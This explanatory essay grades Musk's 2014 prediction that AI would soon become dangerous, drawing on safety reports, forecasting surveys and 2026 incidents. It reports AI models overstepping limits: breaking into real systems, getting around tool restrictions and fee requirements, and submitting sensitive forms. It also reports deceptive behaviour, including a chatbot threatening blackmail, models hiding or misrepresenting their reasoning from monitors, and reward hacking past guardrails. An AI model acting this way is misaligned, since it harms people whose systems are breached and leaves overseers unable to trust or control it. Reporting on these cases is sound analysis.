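If any harm counts as dangerous, Musk's warning had clearly come true by 2024. The *International AI Safety Report* lists scams, sexual images made without consent, biased output and privacy violations among the established harms of general-purpose AI. It also describes harm from the narrow AI systems that warehouses and call centres use to assign tasks, monitor productivity and evaluate workers. Studies show that constant monitoring and machine-set workloads often damage those workers' wellbeing.

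Musk's warning was about whether the makers of an AI could keep control of it, and none of these cases meets those terms. The workplace systems are narrow AI, which he excluded, and employers choose to install them and can remove them. Scams and abusive images come from more general systems, but a person decides to make them and uses the AI as a tool. They are serious problems for police and legislators, as are crimes committed with many other technologies.

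The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), published in May, found broad agreement among experts that known general-purpose systems posed no significant risk of loss of control because they weren't capable enough. The full report reached the same conclusion about newer models. Its writing period ended on 5 December 2024, about three weeks after Musk's ten-year limit, so it is a good record of expert opinion at the deadline. Skeptics did not dominate the project. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has warned of its dangers, chaired it, and its senior advisers included Stuart Russell, who had written the reply most favourable to Musk in 2014.

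Some of the experts thought loss of control within several years was implausible, and others thought it likely. They had already seen early signs of the abilities an AI would need. Outside testers reported that o1, then OpenAI's newest system, had the basic capabilities for simple scheming, which means pursuing a goal by evading human oversight. An early version of another chatbot had told a philosophy professor that it could blackmail and hack the professor. Nobody had intended it to say this, though writing a threat is much easier than carrying one out. Tests since January 2025 have shown further progress in capabilities that could undermine control, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but Musk's ten-year limit had already passed by then.

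Musk's claim about the pace of progress has held up better than his dates. Engineers in 2014 had no scale for testing "close to exponential", but they could later use time horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Their data begin five years after Musk's message and cover only software and research tasks, and models did worse on messy tasks without clear feedback. Even so, the finding shows exponential growth in a fairly broad ability. It also illustrates Lanier's point that knowing a growth rate isn't enough to predict an arrival date. At that rate, GPT-2's two-second time horizon would double ten times in just under six years, reaching about 34 minutes by the end of 2024. An AI that can complete half of the programming tasks of about that length is useful, but it isn't close to being able to overpower its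 makers.

### Verdicts before the deadline

Several writers judged the forecast before its deadline. In an article apparently from 2017, a writer for The Next Web said humanity had passed the first part of the prediction with "limbs intact", although the five-year limit was still about two years away. The writer added that the second part looked more logical by the day.

In 2018, a year before the five-year deadline, the technology publisher Byron Reese wrote *Elon Musk Predicted Artificial Intelligence Would Be 'Seriously Dangerous' by 2019*. He took Musk to mean general AI, since nobody worries that a spam filter will go rogue. General AI did not exist, nobody had shown how to make it, and Reese expected it to take a century or more. He argued that scientists had spent decades trying to model the brain of a worm with 302 neurons and still could not be sure it was possible. He also complained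 that his airline's telephone system had trouble telling an "A" from an "H" or an "8".

Reese was right about the five-year limit and probably about what Musk meant. His reasons for expecting a century's wait are weaker. They depend on the assumption that engineers must understand the brain before they can build something with comparable abilities. But GPT-2, announced within about a year of his article, had learned to write passable paragraphs by training on web pages, without a model of a brain. This shows that AI could keep progressing even though scientists still didn't understand the worm, but it doesn't prove that the same method leads to general AI.

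In the *Fortune* article *Elon Musk's wildest predictions about the future*, Chirinos (2022) wrote that the prediction "could still come true" with two years left. She supported this with a survey in which researchers expected machines to match people at every task by 2060. That is 36 years after Musk's 2024 deadline, so the survey is poor evidence that his prediction would come true in time.

Later comments under *Musk on AGI Timeframes* come closest to a proper assessment of the prediction. "The prediction was wrong, happily!" wrote one reader, who thought the failure made Musk's newer forecast of general AI by 2029 less convincing. Another replied that the ten-year part was "still open, to be fair". The comments date from mid-2022 or later, because Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, date the 2029 forecast to the week of 3 June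 that year. Both readers had a point, since five years had passed without the predicted danger but Musk had said it could take up to ten.

### Putting numbers on it

Forecasting researchers often grade predictions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

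Musk gave no probabilities, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose "in the five year timeframe" meant a 50% chance by November 2019 and "10 years at most" meant a 95% chance by November 2024. If the warning is read as one about loss of control, nothing had happened by either date, and the Brier scores (where lower is better) are 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.95² = 0.90. A skeptic who had given 10% for 2024 would score 0.1² = 0.01.

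Müller and Bostrom's survey does not show that AI scientists were skeptics of that kind. The most-cited authors it polled gave a median 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024. An escape of the kind Musk described would require both general AI and a failure to control it, so a consistent respondent would have given it less than 10%. The survey has no figure for harm from lesser systems, which the same respondent might have thought very likely.

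The interpretation of the warning can also reverse the result. If a judge decides that the general-purpose AI of 2024 was capable of serious harm, the event counts as 1. The 95% forecast then scores 0.05² = 0.0025, almost perfect, and a 10% forecast of the same event scores 0.9² = 0.81. The score also depends on how likely a "risk" is taken to be. If Musk meant only that there was a 10% chance of disaster by 2024, his score is the same as the skeptic's.

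Even with agreed probabilities and an agreed reading of the warning, one outcome is weak evidence about a forecaster. Someone whose 95% forecasts come true 95% of the time still misses one in twenty, and this could have been one of those misses. The outcome is stronger evidence about the forecast itself. The chance of seeing no escape by 2024 was 90% if the skeptic's 10% estimate was right and 5% if the 95% assumed for Musk was right, so the lack of an escape was 18 times as likely on the skeptic's estimate. Musk's five-year and ten-year limits aren't separate tests, because anything that happened by 2019 would also have happened by 2024.

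## What has happened since the ten-year limit passed

Musk's warning may have been early rather than wrong. In 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems during tests, OpenAI withheld a new model because it was too deceptive, and employees of two leading companies doubted that anyone could safely release their strongest systems. None of this was a disaster, but it resembles Musk's warning more closely than anything that had happened by November 2024. Whether he was right but early also depends on what he has predicted since and on how far the experts who disagreed with him have changed their minds.

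### Tests that reached real computers

Musk had feared a superintelligence "escaping into the Internet". The closest event so far happened at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 30 July 2026 the company said that some of its most powerful models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out of it.

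In September Anthropic published an analysis of what the models had understood. Its researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation. Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and did not hide evidence or coordinate with other copies.

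The incidents give the loss-of-control reading some support, since an AI acted on real systems in ways its makers did not want. But it did no serious harm that anyone has reported, and it showed no sign of trying to stay free or pursue a purpose of its own. Anthropic was judging its own product, though it released the transcript so that others could check. The incidents also answer the LessWrong commenter's objection that AI systems only turn an input into an output, because the output can be a command to another computer.

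Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder cases on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone, and got around a token or fee requirement that protected data. It also used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area."

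Anthropic said these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier ones. They add little support for reading Musk's warning as covering any harm, because worse harms had already occurred by 2024. They matter more as small examples of the problem he had in mind, because a model looked for a way around a restriction.

### Models that companies hesitate to release

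On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) agreed with the decision but thought a private company should not be the one to make it.

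Musk doubted that AI companies could "shape and control" their systems. OpenAI's training failed to shape this one as intended, but OpenAI found the fault in testing before the planned release. The episode fits the capability reading best, because it concerns what a model might do.

The strongest evidence for Musk's warning came on 24 November, when *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The report, which drew on more than two dozen sources, said the models had been "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control" in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

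Part of the problem comes from reinforcement learning, the method behind DeepMind's Atari program. A model trained with rewards can learn to cheat to get them, even by bypassing safety guardrails. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning that models wrote out before acting, but Mills reported that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

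If the sources are right, the capability reading now has strong support, and the loss-of-control reading has more than it had in 2024. But the sources are anonymous, the article does not describe the tests, and failing to contain a model in a test is different from losing control of it. Mills also wrote that an unreleased version of Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, but that the internal models fell short of superintelligence. The article attributes some of the industry's worst safety incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, but that hack was a security breach and not the disaster Musk's message implied.

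The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is less alarming. It concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed before release. Experts still disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was, and regaining control could be expensive or even impossible, according to the summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The report came out months before the July incidents and Mills's article, so it can't show what the newest models can do.

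### What Musk predicted next

Musk kept making dated forecasts, but mostly about how capable AI would become. In July 2020 he told *The New York Times* that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. He added a much softer warning than the one in his 2014 message, saying that this "doesn't mean that everything goes to hell in five years", only that things would get "unstable or weird", as quoted in The Independent's *Elon Musk claims AI will overtake humans 'in less than five years'*.

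In 2022 Musk expected general AI by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus offered to bet against him and proposed five tests, of which an AI would have to pass three. The tests were explaining what happens in a film, answering questions about a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk had not replied when they published the offer. His forecast lacked a way to settle whether it had come true. The tests would have provided one, although they measure ability rather than danger.

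In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year" and smarter than all humans within five years (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). That October, he said AI would be able to do anything a person can within a year or two, and would match all humans combined perhaps three years after that. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*, reported these remarks along with Musk's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad". Musk had not given a probability in his 2014 message, and he set no date for this one.

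Musk wrote in a post that his company xAI had "a chance of reaching AGI with Grok 5", the next version of its chatbot. The Independent's September 2025 headline, *Elon Musk says the next version of Grok will be AGI*, overstates his claim.

His most recent forecasts come from an interview with *The Economist* in July 2026. According to the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he thought AI might exceed "the sum of human intelligence" in roughly five years. When the interviewer asked whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years, he replied, "I think it is unlikely." He evidently meant that human control was unlikely, since he went on to say how hard it was to imagine chimpanzees in charge of a far more intelligent species.

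| Date | Forecast | Implied year | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in under five years | 2025 | Missed |
| 2022 | General AI by 2029 | 2029 | Open |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than all humans within five years | 2029 | Open |
| October 2024 | AI able to do anything a person can in a year or two | 2026 | Missed |
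| October 2024 | AI able to match all humans combined about three years after that | 2028 or 2029 | Open |
| September 2025 | "A chance" of general AI with Grok 5 | None given | Too vague to grade |
| July 2026 | AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years | 2031 | Open |
| July 2026 | Humans unlikely to be in control in ten years | 2036 | Open |

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, also counts the forecast for the end of 2025 as missed. Four of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026 were wrong, so Musk is not unusual in this.

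It is less clear that the prediction was wrong for October 2024, because AI improved so much in those two years. But even forecasters who expect very fast progress don't expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers until 2027, so people could still do some work that AI could not.

### Was he nearer than the experts?

The argument that Musk was right but early depends on comparing his date with those of the experts Müller and Bostrom surveyed, whose median dates for human-level AI fell around 2040 to 2050. If general AI arrives before 2037, the midpoint between Musk's ten-year limit of 2024 and 2050, his date will have been closer than 2050.

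Some forecasters now expect general AI well before 2037. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). In a survey described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecast for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030.

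Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. They changed their forecast because METR, one of the outside groups that tested GPT-4o, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR considered any figure from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up.

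Forecasts from larger groups of experts have changed less. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. By 2023 the date was 2047, as *Futures with Digital Minds* notes. The newest expert survey on the question, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, has a median of 2050, the same year the most-cited AI scientists gave more than a decade earlier.

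The match is partly a coincidence, because the two surveys used different definitions. The older survey required only ordinary human skill at most jobs. The new panel's definition required AI to outperform the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work and cost no more than five times as much as a person, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether such forecasts can be graded. Panellists were also estimating when most of the panel would agree that general AI existed, and agreement could lag behind the technology. They answered in April and May 2026, before the July incidents and METR's estimate.

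*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of this kind may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field, and that the wording of a question can change the answers substantially. The researchers who gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task gave 2116 when asked about automating every occupation.

Experts have moved closer to Musk's view of the danger. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is better evidence for Musk than the dates for human-level AI, because his message was about danger and never said when human-level AI would arrive.

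### The five years that keep starting again

The reply to the claim that Musk was right but early is that he keeps moving the date. In April 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than all humans within five years, by 2029. In July 2026 he expected AI to exceed all humans combined in about five years, in 2031. The wording differs slightly, but the predicted date moved about two years later in a little over two years.

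Suppose someone says every November from 2014 onwards that an event will happen within five years, and it happens in November 2031. Of the seventeen forecasts made by the end of 2030, only the last five come true. The forecaster deserves little credit for those five, because he would have made them whatever the evidence. Musk's forecasts have been somewhat less regular. His 2022 forecast was seven years ahead, and one of those from October 2024 was only a year or two ahead.

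Repeating a five-year warning can also be reasonable. If a disaster has a 10% chance of happening each year, the chance of one within the next five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and it remains 41% after every quiet year. A person living under a volcano with those odds might correctly repeat the same warning for decades.

This defence works for "the risk is in the five year timeframe" but not for "10 years at most". If the second phrase meant a 95% chance of disaster within ten years, the yearly risk would be about 26%. At that rate, the chance of no disaster in the twelve years to November 2026 is about 3%. The lack of a disaster is therefore strong evidence against the ten-year limit, even if the danger is now growing.

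The annual *State of AI Report* grades its own predictions, and according to Lee, a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them, not just the easiest. By that rule, Musk's message can't be graded only on the part that has aged best. If the message is read as a warning about loss of control, the events of 2026 partly meet the conditions of general AI and escape, but they caused no harm on the scale Musk implied.

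### Musk's own part in the race

Musk also helped bring about the progress he had warned of. He told *The Economist* that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and that Anthropic, which he called the current leader, had split off from it. In *Elon Musk on AI*, he said these steps had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention". He said he could be sad about it or "join the club".

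The Independent pointed out that Musk's company xAI launched Grok eight months after he signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training powerful AI. In October 2024, he put the chance of AI going bad at 10% to 20%. By then, xAI had raised $6 billion that year and was reportedly seeking more at a valuation of about $40 billion.

In July 2025, the day before Musk presented Grok 4, his chatbot Grok posted attacks on Jews on his social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". At the presentation, Musk said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, wrote that Musk had put speed ahead of safety to catch up with OpenAI.

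This complicates the credit Musk can claim, though it doesn't make the danger less real, and a man who thinks he can't stop a race may have honest reasons to enter it. If general AI arrives sooner than experts expected in 2014, it will be partly because of companies he founded or funded. He also now has a product to sell, and Morris noted that Musk's forecasts are often premature, especially about things he is selling.

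Musk's preferred remedy has also changed, from regulation in 2014 to having rival companies review each other's models in July 2026. He doubted that officials would understand the models well enough. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) also quotes him as saying that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it".

Less than two months later he was supporting a slowdown. *Маск напомнил о своем давнем предупреждении об угрозе искусственного интеллекта* (Карымова, 2026), a Russian news story of 13 September, reports that he also reminded his followers on X of his early warnings by reposting one from 2014 and noting that it was twelve years old. He reposted the August tweet comparing AI to nuclear weapons, not the Edge.org message. The tweet has held up better because it gave no date for the danger.
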